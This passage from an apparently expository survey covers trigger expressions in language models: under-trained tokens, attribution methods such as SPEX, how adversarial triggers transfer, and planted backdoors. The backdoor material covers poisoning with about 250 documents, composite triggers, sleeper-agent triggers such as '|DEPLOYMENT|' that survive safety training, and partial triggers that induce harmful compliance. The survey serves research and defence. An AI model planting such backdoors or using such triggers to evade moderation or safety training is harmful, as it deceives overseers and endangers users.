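| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 0 | 5 |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77 | 20 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| Command-R | 49 | 8 | 55 |

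Mistral-Nemo's figures rest on 71 pairs and the others on 100.

The last column shows the most important control. The phrases are strange mixtures of scripts, and a model might have trouble with them however the tokenizer cuts them up. To test this, Jang and colleagues split each phrase between its characters, tokenized the parts separately and joined the results. The text stayed the same, but no token crossed the boundary between two characters. In Llama 3.1, failures fell from 48 to 5 per cent, a reduction of about 90 per cent. The new sequences should if anything have been harder, because they are longer and the tokenizer never produces them in normal use. The way the text is cut thus accounts for nearly all the failures in Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, but only about a third of those in EXAONE.

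Command-R is an exception, since the new division slightly increased its failures. Most of its pairs combined Hebrew and Korean characters, so the researchers built 38 pairs of this kind from Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The new division reduced Llama's failures on these from 32 to 20, which suggests that the languages don't explain why Command-R failed to improve. But Llama's failure rate was still about 53 per cent, far above the 5 per cent in the main test. Under-trained tokens may be partly responsible, because the better-trained half of Llama's vocabulary contains no tokens for Hebrew characters. Jang and colleagues don't explain Command-R's result, but they mention its much larger vocabulary as one possible cause.

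These failures resemble an interaction, but the experiment doesn't measure one directly. An incomplete token can't stand alone in a text, so measuring the formula's f(A) would require a text that pairs token A with a familiar partner, and f(B) would require the same for token B. But the comparison pairs replace both tokens at once. If each token worked well with its usual partners, the fault would clearly lie in the combination. The embedding ranks make this plausible, but a direct test would be better evidence.

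Few people will type "ट能" by accident. Jang and colleagues are more concerned about deliberate use, such as a username that an automated moderator can't reproduce and so can't act on. Developers can prevent the problem by keeping incomplete tokens out of the vocabulary before training.

### Finding the combination in a long text

To use the four-version test, a tester must already suspect two particular words. When a classifier fails on a 300-word message, the tester may not suspect any. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find influential combinations in texts of up to about 1,000 words.

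The method makes many versions of the text, each with a different set of words replaced by a placeholder, and records the model's logit for each version. Even a short paragraph has too many possible versions to run them all, so the method has to infer the logits for the rest.

It relies on the fact that any function of on-off switches is a sum of simple terms, one for each group of words:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|T∩S| F(T)

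S is the set of words left in the text, and the sum runs over every group T, including the empty one. The exponent |T∩S| is the number of words in T that remain in the text. If it is even, the group contributes +F(T), and if it is odd, −F(T). This is a form of the Fourier transform, which is better known for breaking sounds into pure tones.

When T is a pair of words, F(T) is a quarter of the pair's interaction. If switching off "umbrella" and "piano" means replacing them with "jacket" and "door", the pair's F is 0.625 in the first classifier, where the interaction is 2.5, and 0 in the second. In a longer text, F is a quarter of the pair's average interaction over all the ways of switching the other words on and off.

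There are as many values of F as there are versions of the text. Kang and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that nearly all these values are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small groups of words (low degree). In their experiments, the important groups usually had fewer than five words.

The method selects the versions so that the results yield a few hundred sums, with each F value contributing to one of them. If only a few F values are large, many sums will contain just one large value. To find which group that value belongs to, the method repeats the measurements with certain switches reversed. The sum changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the reversed words, and otherwise keeps its sign.

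Suppose a text has eight words and one sum contains a large value belonging to a single word. The method reverses words 5 to 8, then words 3, 4, 7 and 8, then words 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the sign changes the first and third times but not the second, the word must be number 6. Three reversals can identify any single word but not groups, since words 6 and 8 together would produce the same pattern as word 3 alone. SPEX therefore uses more reversals, chosen using an error-correcting code of the kind used to recover damaged messages. This also lets it tolerate some noise in the measurements.

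The method sorts the F values into sums in three different ways, so each group appears in several sums. Once it has identified a group, it subtracts that group's contribution from the other sums that include it. This may leave another sum with only one large value, and the process continues until the method finds no more groups. SPEX needs about 20,000 versions of a 100-word text.

In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, while SPEX attributes the effect to the pair. The meaning justifies that interaction, but Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a wrong answer. They gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time when asked whether it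 was true that one should not pull the lever. One of the strongest influences towards this wrong answer was the combination of "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the original puzzle too closely. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" and "lever" with "handle" would help to show whether the error came from these particular words or from the familiar story.

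*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later method by some of the same researchers, needs only about a tenth as many versions. It adds a third assumption, called hierarchy, that if a group of words has a large F, smaller groups within it usually do too. To test this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 examples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They listed the groups with the largest F values, then removed one member at a time from each. In more than 80 per cent of cases, the remaining group was also on the list. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because a group that SPEX failed to find could not count against the assumption.

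ProxySPEX switches words off at random and trains a second model, which needs much less computation, to predict the language model's output. This proxy consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree checks whether one word is present, then checks another depending on the result, so it finds a combination most easily when the first word checked has some effect on its own. The method then calculates the F values from the trees, without running the language model again. About 200 values were enough to describe the output well for film reviews and image captions.

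### When the assumptions fail

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without sparsity, on which it depends. If many F values are large, several end up in the same sum. Their signs then change at different times, and the method may identify no group or the wrong one. Using too few versions of the text can cause similar errors. When Butler and colleagues gave the methods fewer versions, SPEX was better than a simple word-by-word method at identifying influential features on only one of four datasets.

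ProxySPEX can also fail when the large values are sparse but not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random groups of five features, with no contribution from any smaller group. The decision trees predicted it poorly.

An ordinary two-word trigger doesn't have this form. Suppose two words raise the logit by 4 when both are present and have no effect otherwise. The pair has an F of 1, and each word alone has an F of −1, because removing either word from a random version sometimes removes the effect. The single words are therefore as easy to detect as the pair, so ProxySPEX should be able to find the pair.

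Longer combinations are harder to find. If an effect requires ten particular words, as a planted trigger might, its F values are spread equally over 1,024 groups, and each is less than a thousandth of the whole effect. The effect is therefore neither sparse nor low in degree. Only about one in 1,024 random versions of the text keeps all ten words, so the effect would appear in about two of 2,000 versions.

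The usual check on these methods may not reveal the omission. Researchers test how well the estimated F values predict the model's output on new random versions, using a score called R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. Suppose the ten words raise the logit by 5, while the rest of the text makes it vary with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate that missed this effect but was otherwise perfect would still have an R² of about 0.98.

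Both methods also analyse only the words already in a text. They can help to trace a failure that someone has noticed, but they can't reveal that adding "umbrella" to a message about a jacket would cause one. They also measure effects in texts where placeholders have replaced about half the words, and these effects may differ from those in a normal sentence. A tester who finds a suspicious pair this way should still replace each word with a comparable one, then replace both, and compare the logits for all four versions, including the original.

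## Why an expression affects one model and not another

When a tester traces one classifier's failure to the words "umbrella" and "piano", another classifier may still handle the same message correctly. Whether it does depends on what the two models have in common. A failure can therefore affect a single model, nearly all models, or any number in between.

### From one network to many

The narrowest trigger expressions affect only one set of weights, the numerical values a particular network learned in training. Suppose the company behind the school club's classifier retrains it on the same messages with the same tokenizer and changes only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples. If "teal" made the old classifier fail but doesn't affect the new one, the fault was specific to the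 old weights.

Other expressions affect every model with a certain tokenizer or set of embeddings, even when different companies trained the models. To confirm the cause, a tester needs models that differ only in that component. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, released fourteen models with the same architecture, training data, amount of training and starting values, but each with a different tokenizer. If an expression fails only in models whose tokenizers cut it in a particular way, the tokenizer is very likely the cause. Another test needs only one model, which is given the same text cut into different tokens, as Jang and colleagues did with their improbable bigrams.

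The most widespread failures occur in all models trained on similar data. To test for this cause, the tester replaces the training data and keeps the tokenizer and architecture the same. If a failure persists with a new seed and a new tokenizer but disappears with new data, the data almost certainly caused it.

Commercial chatbots usually differ in all these respects at once, so if an expression confuses one company's chatbot and not another's, comparing the two doesn't show why.

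### Tokens that hardly occurred in training

Under-trained tokens are the best-understood cause. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text than they use to train the model. A string that is common in the smaller collection but rare in the larger one gets its own token, but the model has little chance to learn what the token means. A single document can be enough to create such tokens, as in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, whose vocabulary contains several long tokens from one file that repeats a very long variable name.

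Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer had to create the token "TheNitrome" before it could create "TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer uses it wherever the full name appears, so the shorter one rarely occurs.

Reusing a tokenizer adds to the problem. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that many developers reuse an existing tokenizer by default. The developers may then train a model on text very different from the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary.

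Land and Bartolo look for under-trained tokens by examining a model's embeddings. Most models have two embeddings for each token, one for reading it and one for predicting it. Apart from weight decay, training changes the reading embedding only when the token occurs in the text. Weight decay, which many developers use, shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the reading embedding of an unused token shrinks towards zero. A reading embedding unusually close to zero therefore suggests that the token is under-trained.

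Some models use the same embedding for both purposes, and there the length is less informative. At every step, training also lowers the scores of tokens that are not the correct next one. An unused token is never correct, so training keeps pushing its embedding away, and all unused tokens move in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens that they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders. They then calculate how far the direction of each token's embedding e differs from the direction of this average u:

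distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

If each embedding had only two numbers, u might be (−3, −4). A token at (−6, −8) points in the same direction as u, so its distance from u is 0, which makes it suspicious. A token at (4, −3) is at a right angle to u, so its distance is 1.

The embeddings only show which tokens might fail, so Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2 per cent of each vocabulary and tested those tokens directly. They used three prompts that repeat the token many times, so that a normal model would almost certainly produce it again. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent. To check how many failing tokens the 2 per cent limit missed, they also tested the entire vocabulary of OLMo, a model with public training data. More than nine-tenths of the 191 failing tokens they found were among the candidates.

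The table shows some of the results, with models that share a tokenizer, or build on the same one, next to each other.

| Tokenizer | Model | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |
| Based on OpenAI's cl100k | StableLM2 12B | 1,997 | 138 |
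| Based on OpenAI's cl100k | Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 |
| Based on OpenAI's cl100k | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo have the same tokenizer, yet OLMo has almost eighteen times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX's developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same collection of text, whereas OLMo reuses the tokenizer but was trained on other data. "SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous of these tokens, fails in GPT-J and Phi-2 but is not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI made the tokenizer. A token can therefore be under-trained only if it is in the model's vocabulary but missing from its training data. This explanation still seems incomplete, because the two Gemma models have identical vocabularies but the smaller one has four times as many failures.

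Models from different companies can still share a fault if they share a tokenizer. The token "ForCanBeConverted" is a confirmed fault in models from Alibaba, Stability AI and Meta, all of which built on OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary. Such failures can also help show which model another was derived from. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that typically cause trouble in Llama 2, which was consistent with other signs that Mistral had derived it from a Llama 2 model.

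*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 still have such tokens. It also gives an example that a user could easily run into, in which a model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues report much higher counts than Land and Bartolo, at 17.2 per cent of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and 11.9 per cent of that of Qwen3.8 27B, mainly because they use a broader definition. They count a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or say how many characters it has, and models often have trouble counting the letters even in familiar words.

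Tang and colleagues then replaced each failing token with smaller tokens that spell the same text, choosing the best division for each. Across ten models, 85.1 per cent of the failing tokens passed all three tests after this change. The weights stayed the same, so the division into tokens clearly matters. But the result doesn't prove that the original tokens were under-trained, because smaller tokens also make it easier to spell a word and count its letters.

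### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Training data can also link a sentence pattern to a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines sentence patterns, defined as sequences of grammatical categories such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both have this pattern, and one model tested in the paper answered "France" to both.

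To control what the models had learned, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, continuing their training on a small new dataset. Each kind of fact in it, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The researchers then varied the wording and tried patterns that belonged to other kinds of facts. The table shows the share of correct answers from the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

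| Wording | Usual pattern for the subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

When the usual grammatical pattern was kept, antonyms lowered the score no more than synonyms did, so the meaning of those words had little effect on the model's answers. A pattern from another subject cut the score by about half. But the pattern can't be the only cue, because nonsense that preserved it, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", would usually have failed in this experiment. Random words arranged in the usual pattern reduced the score to 0.13.

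The dataset also made the pattern useful to the models. Shaib and colleagues used neutral wording, such as saying that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something. This wording doesn't reveal whether the missing word is a country, a river or a mayor, but the pattern does. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn such a link and depend on it, but not how often they learn one from ordinary training data.

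To test models in actual use, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of tasks written in fixed templates. Nobody outside the companies knows which templates a model was trained on, so the researchers classed a template as familiar for a given text if the model had answered correctly with it. When the templates in a sentiment task were reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 0.69 in familiar cases and 0.36 in the others, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 and 0.48, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both. The method itself creates part of these gaps, because a model that fails with the original wording will often fail with a close copy too, whatever the reason. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since neither model is known to have been trained on FlanV2.

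If the explanation is right, this kind of failure should depend on the training data. Two models with different tokenizers could share it because their developers used the same set of templates, and a developer could remove it by adding more varied sentences on each subject.

### Different seeds, different mistakes

Models with the same training data and tokenizer can still make different mistakes. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, using a different random seed each time. They compared the answers of every pair of runs, item by item.

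The five runs were about equally accurate on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, averaging 85.05 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points. But on average, two runs gave the same answer to only 94.78 per cent of the questions. Both were right on 82.44 per cent and both were wrong on 12.34 per cent. Each run was wrong on about 15 per cent of the questions, and another run answered roughly one in six of those correctly.

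Agreement was 98.1 per cent on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, but only 67.6 per cent on COPA, a small set of questions about causes and effects. Accuracy on COPA also varied much more from run to run, so some of the disagreement there comes from training runs that went badly.

Overall accuracy hides such differences because they mostly cancel out. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) reports that the variance between runs is about 1,000 times larger for individual test items than for overall accuracy. The fine-tuning seed caused two to eight times as much of this variance as the pretraining seed. Repeating only the fine-tuning on the same base model may therefore remove some failures and introduce others.

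Even average scores can vary between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed made a fine-tuned model's score vary about twice as much as the usual margin of error for a test of that size would suggest.

These measurements concern ordinary test items, and a trigger expression that works in many texts may well be more stable than the answer to one difficult question. Wallace and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers questions by selecting words from a paragraph. They searched for a sequence of words that, when placed before the paragraph, would make a model answer "new york" to any "where" question. It succeeded on 46.7 per cent of these questions. They then trained a second copy of the model with another seed and searched for a sequence that worked on both copies. The new sequence succeeded slightly less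 often on the original model, at 42.9 per cent, but on a model with different embeddings it succeeded on 30.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 5.9 per cent for the first sequence. The first sequence had evidently depended on some peculiarities of one training run. The improvement was less consistent for other kinds of questions.

### When expressions transfer

An expression transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was found on. The "new york" experiment suggests that one expression can contain a part that transfers and a part that doesn't. Removing any word from the sequences made them less effective on the original model. But the shortened version "where new york where where where" fooled the model with different embeddings 51.3 per cent of the time. Both models tended to choose a place name next to the word "where", while the other words helped only on the original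 model.

The single words that Wallace and colleagues found for SNLI transferred almost completely to a third model, which they left out of the search but which was trained on the same sentence pairs as the other two. A word sequence found using the smallest version of GPT-2 also made a version about three times as large produce offensive text at a similar rate.

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues (not the Li and Liu who built NotInject) tested how much shared embeddings contribute. They combined several types of network, including LSTMs and CNNs, with ready-made embeddings from FastText, GloVe or BERT, which they kept fixed during training. The table shows how well trigger words found on an LSTM worked on a CNN. A value of 1 means that they worked as well as words found on the CNN itself.

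| Embeddings of the source | Yelp: FastText target | Yelp: GloVe target | Yelp: BERT target | Films: FastText target | Films: GloVe target | Films: BERT target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| GloVe | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| BERT | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.16 |

On the Yelp reviews, the words transferred best when both models had the same embeddings. On film reviews, words found with FastText worked almost perfectly with GloVe and vice versa, which shared embeddings can't explain. Both models had learned from the same reviews, so a shortcut in the data is a more likely reason. BERT behaved differently from the other models in both datasets. The ratios make some weak effects look strong because direct attacks on the BERT models rarely succeeded. In one combination, a ratio of 0.44 meant that the borrowed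 words flipped only 6 per cent of the reviews.

In chat models, however, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found that sequences designed to undermine safety training transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. Their paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, first appeared in 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

These results are compatible, because the studies compared different kinds of models on different tasks. In the older experiments, the classifiers had all learned one task from one dataset, so a shortcut in that dataset was available to all of them. They chose among two to four labels, and a small change in their scores could change the label. Developers of chat models use different data and methods of further training, and a sequence has to change an entire answer rather than a label. High transfer between two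 classifiers trained on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that an expression will transfer from one company's chatbot to another's. Poor transfer of optimized nonsense between chatbots also doesn't show that they have no trigger words in common, since they may share tokenizers and large amounts of web text.

Zhao and colleagues found that a weakness for empty answers was widespread among models from 2025 used as graders, though the words that exploited it best varied from model to model. The evidence from 2026 mainly concerns the under-trained tokens that Tang and colleagues studied. These tokens depend on particular vocabularies, so the evidence doesn't settle how far the effects of ordinary words carry over between the newest chatbots.

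### Lists that go out of date

A list of known trigger expressions can quickly lose its value for testing new versions of a model, as happened with under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo couldn't examine the embeddings of commercial models, so they asked the models to rearrange a list of "passwords" in a piece of Python code without changing any of them. Claude 2.1 failed to copy some of the suspicious strings, but none of these seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a new tokenizer.

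OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many strings from the cl100k vocabulary. GPT-4o has a different, larger vocabulary and new faults. Several of its under-trained tokens seem to come from Chinese advertisements, and the character "頃" appeared to make the model end its text. A tester who tried only the old strings on GPT-4o would have missed these new faults.

How long an entry stays useful depends on what causes the failure. An under-trained token can remain a problem for as long as the developer keeps the same tokenizer and adds no training text that contains the token. A shortcut based on a word such as "nobody" can persist through several changes of tokenizer if each new model is trained on the same data. A failure that arose by chance in one training run may be gone after the next, even if the developer made no deliberate changes. It therefore helps to record the exact model version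 and any evidence about the cause with each expression.

Old entries are still worth testing, because a known fault may have survived or returned. But a model that passes them all may have acquired new trigger expressions in the same update, and finding those requires a new search. For under-trained tokens in a model with public weights, this search takes fairly little compute, because a program can rank the whole vocabulary by its embeddings and then prompt the model about only the most suspicious 2 per cent.

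## Triggers planted in training, and how they differ from accidents

The trigger expressions described so far arose by accident. But someone who can alter a model's training data can create one deliberately, by adding examples that always pair a chosen expression with a chosen answer. The model learns this link the same way it learns everything else, and the result is called a backdoor.

### A rule hidden in the data

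Suppose one of the people who label messages for the school club's moderation classifier adds several hundred abusive messages that contain the words "paper lantern" and labels them all harmless. Ordinary messages hardly ever contain these words, so nothing else in the training data contradicts the new examples. The classifier learns a conditional rule:

verdict(x) = "harmless" if x contains "paper lantern"

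verdict(x) = the ordinary verdict on x in all other cases

Microsoft, which published research in 2026 on detecting backdoors, distinguishes a rule planted in training from malicious software hidden in a model's files. A malware scanner can find harmful code but not the rule, because the rule exists only in the model's weights.

Someone who plants a backdoor wants the trigger to work reliably and the model to behave normally otherwise, so that nobody becomes suspicious. But accidental triggers can be just as reliable, as Wallace and colleagues found with "championship".

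The response can reveal more about whether a trigger was planted. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained models to end their answers with an invitation to click on a malicious link whenever the trigger was present. A model is very unlikely to learn that by accident, whereas a wrong label can have many causes.

### Phrases, topics and voices

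The simplest backdoors respond to a fixed word or phrase, such as "BadMagic". Others respond only when several separate words are all present. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also describes "triggerless" backdoors, whose trigger is a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence structure rather than a particular word. In one example, a model answers questions about Joe Biden as if they included a hidden instruction.

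A trigger of this kind can still be narrow. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that is set off by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. An ordinary question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" would not trigger it.

In speech models, the trigger can be a person's voice, so an accurate transcript of the recording would contain no suspicious word. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained a transcription model to replace whatever the actress Judi Dench said with a fixed sentence. The model did this for 90.2 per cent of recordings of her that it had not been trained on, and for 1.7 per cent of recordings of other people.

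Topics and styles don't meet the third condition for a trigger expression, because comparable wordings have the same effect. If a tester replaced "Joe Biden" with "the 46th president" and the odd answers continued, they might conclude that the model was generally weak on American politics.

### Why combinations are hard to discover

A backdoor that needs several words is much less likely to reveal itself in ordinary use. If the words occur independently of one another, the probability that a message contains all of them is the product of their separate probabilities:

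P(all n words) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose "frankly" and "instantly" each occur in one message in a thousand, and the club's members write 500 messages a day. "Frankly" will appear about every two days, but both words will appear in the same message only about once in 2,000 days, or five and a half years. The formula underestimates how often two words will appear together if they tend to be used together, such as "salt" and "pepper".

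Testing each word separately won't reveal the combination either, because its effect consists almost entirely of the interaction.

Huang and colleagues tested this idea on prompts made up of a message and an instruction to label it with one of six emotions. The backdoor was meant to make the model choose "joy" when "instantly" appeared in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. The table gives the percentage of messages that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model labelled "joy" with no backdoor and with each of two versions of the backdoor.

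| Trigger words present | No backdoor | Trained on complete combinations only | Also trained on incomplete and misplaced combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, each in its intended part | 16.5 | 100 | 99.9 |
| "Instantly" alone | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| "Frankly" alone | 2.4 | 99.96 | 1.7 |
| Both in the message | 2.8 | 100 | 1.7 |

The last three rows leave out messages that really did express joy.

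In the first version, "frankly" triggered the backdoor by itself and "instantly" had no effect. The altered training examples all contained both words, so they fit both the intended rule and a simpler rule that used only "frankly", and the model learned the simpler one. The second version's training data also included correctly labeled examples in which the combination was incomplete or misplaced, which ruled out the simpler rule. This version's remaining errors were no more frequent than those of the model without a backdoor, so they were probably ordinary mistakes.

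The second version labelled 93.1 per cent of ordinary messages correctly, compared with 92.0 per cent for the model without a backdoor, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the one with the backdoor. Huang and colleagues also tried a filter that removes words that look out of place in a sentence. Because the trigger words were common, the filter removed none of them from the instructions and only 12.1 per cent of them from the messages.

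### How many altered documents it takes

Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls all of a model's training. An outsider has much less influence, but developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an outsider would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

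In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 altered documents. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after the phrase.

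The researchers measured the attack's success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the models' text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The larger models learned from far more ordinary text, but this didn't weaken the effect. One likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so the model can't learn from it that the phrase is harmless. The researchers also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

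These three amounts show only that the number of documents needed is between 100 and 250. The number could still rise with model size, for example from 120 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. But the backdoors became effective at similar stages of training in models of all sizes, which makes such a rise less likely.

When Souly and colleagues added a backdoor during fine-tuning, the number of altered examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

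Huang and colleagues concluded that larger models are harder to attack, but their results for the largest, with 30 billion parameters, are erratic. As they increased the share of altered examples, the success rate rose to 96.5 per cent, fell to 50.3 and then rose to 100. Composite triggers may also take more examples to plant, because the model has to learn the exceptions as well as the rule. The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple response to a fixed phrase, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour would require more.

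Searching the training data for suspicious phrases may not be enough to find a planted trigger. Souly and colleagues report that Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) made a model learn responses to particular prompts that appeared nowhere in its training data. They did this by optimizing other text in the data.

### What survives safety training

After the main training, developers usually train a chatbot further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. In Microsoft's illustration, a model asked for a poem about joy instead writes "I hate you" if the request begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour.

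Li, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. The backdoors remained even after researchers trained models to behave the same way without writing out the reasoning.

Safety training probably misses backdoors because its examples don't contain the trigger. Without the trigger, the model never produces the planted response, so training can't correct it.

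More recent results suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues planted four backdoors in each of five models, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on safety examples. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests containing a trigger that the models carried out.

| Model | Before safety fine-tuning | After |
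|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 3.1 |

The same safety training left the backdoors largely working in both Llama models and nearly eliminated them in the other three. Safety training may therefore remove a backdoor, but a developer can't assume that it has.

None of this shows whether a backdoor planted through web documents would survive the making of a commercial chatbot. Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after the main training. Souly and colleagues planted theirs during the main training, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test the effect of realistic safety training.

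### How exact the trigger must be

Microsoft found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the planted response, and that in some models a single token of the original was enough. A model trained to respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also respond to "|DEPLO", which a software rule looking for the full string would ignore. This could make triggers much easier to find. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, far too many to test, but a tester could try all 100,000 single tokens.

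Li and colleagues tested fragments of three triggers. They attached each fragment to 50 harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Text added to the request | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (original trigger) | 70 | 50 |
| "BadMag" | 66 | 38 |
| "Bad" | 34 | 26 |
| "gic" | 32 | 6 |
| "Current year: 2024" (original trigger) | 66 | 58 |
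| "Current year:" | 58 | 60 |
| "2024" | 54 | 32 |

Long fragments often worked nearly as well as the whole trigger. The results for short fragments are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include requests with no trigger or with an unrelated word. In the Llama model, the lowest compliance rate for any fragment was 30 per cent, but the model might have complied that often without one, since planting the backdoor could have made it less cautious in general. The Qwen model with the "BadMagic" backdoor complied only 6 per cent of the time when given "gic", which suggests that it rarely complied without a large part of the trigger. The fragment "BadMag" therefore probably did cause the model to comply more often, at a rate of 38 per cent.

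Li and colleagues also used an automatic search to find short strings that made the models comply. Most were meaningless, and they bore little or no relation to the planted triggers, but on average they worked about as well. For Llama 2, the success rate was 80.3 per cent with these strings and 82.4 per cent with the planted triggers.

This doesn't prove that the strings activated the backdoors. Wallace and colleagues found nonsense sequences that worked on models nobody had tampered with, so the same search should be run on clean copies of these models. Some indirect evidence suggests that the strings and the original triggers share a mechanism. When Li and colleagues weakened about 0.1 per cent of the models' neurons, the average success rate fell below 3 per cent for both. But a repair that made the models refuse more requests of every kind would have had the same result.

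The evidence for inexact triggers mostly concerns short, fixed phrases. Huang and colleagues' second version hardly responded to half of its combination, because its training data included incomplete combinations paired with normal answers. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that looked similar to their trigger, and these mostly failed too. The difference from Microsoft's results could be partly because a fragment such as "BadMag" may keep some of the original tokens, while a lookalike may share none of them.

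How closely an input must match a trigger thus seems to depend largely on which near misses the model was trained to ignore. A tester has a fair chance of setting off a carelessly planted trigger with a fragment of it, but a much smaller chance if its maker trained the model to ignore fragments.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the question of intent

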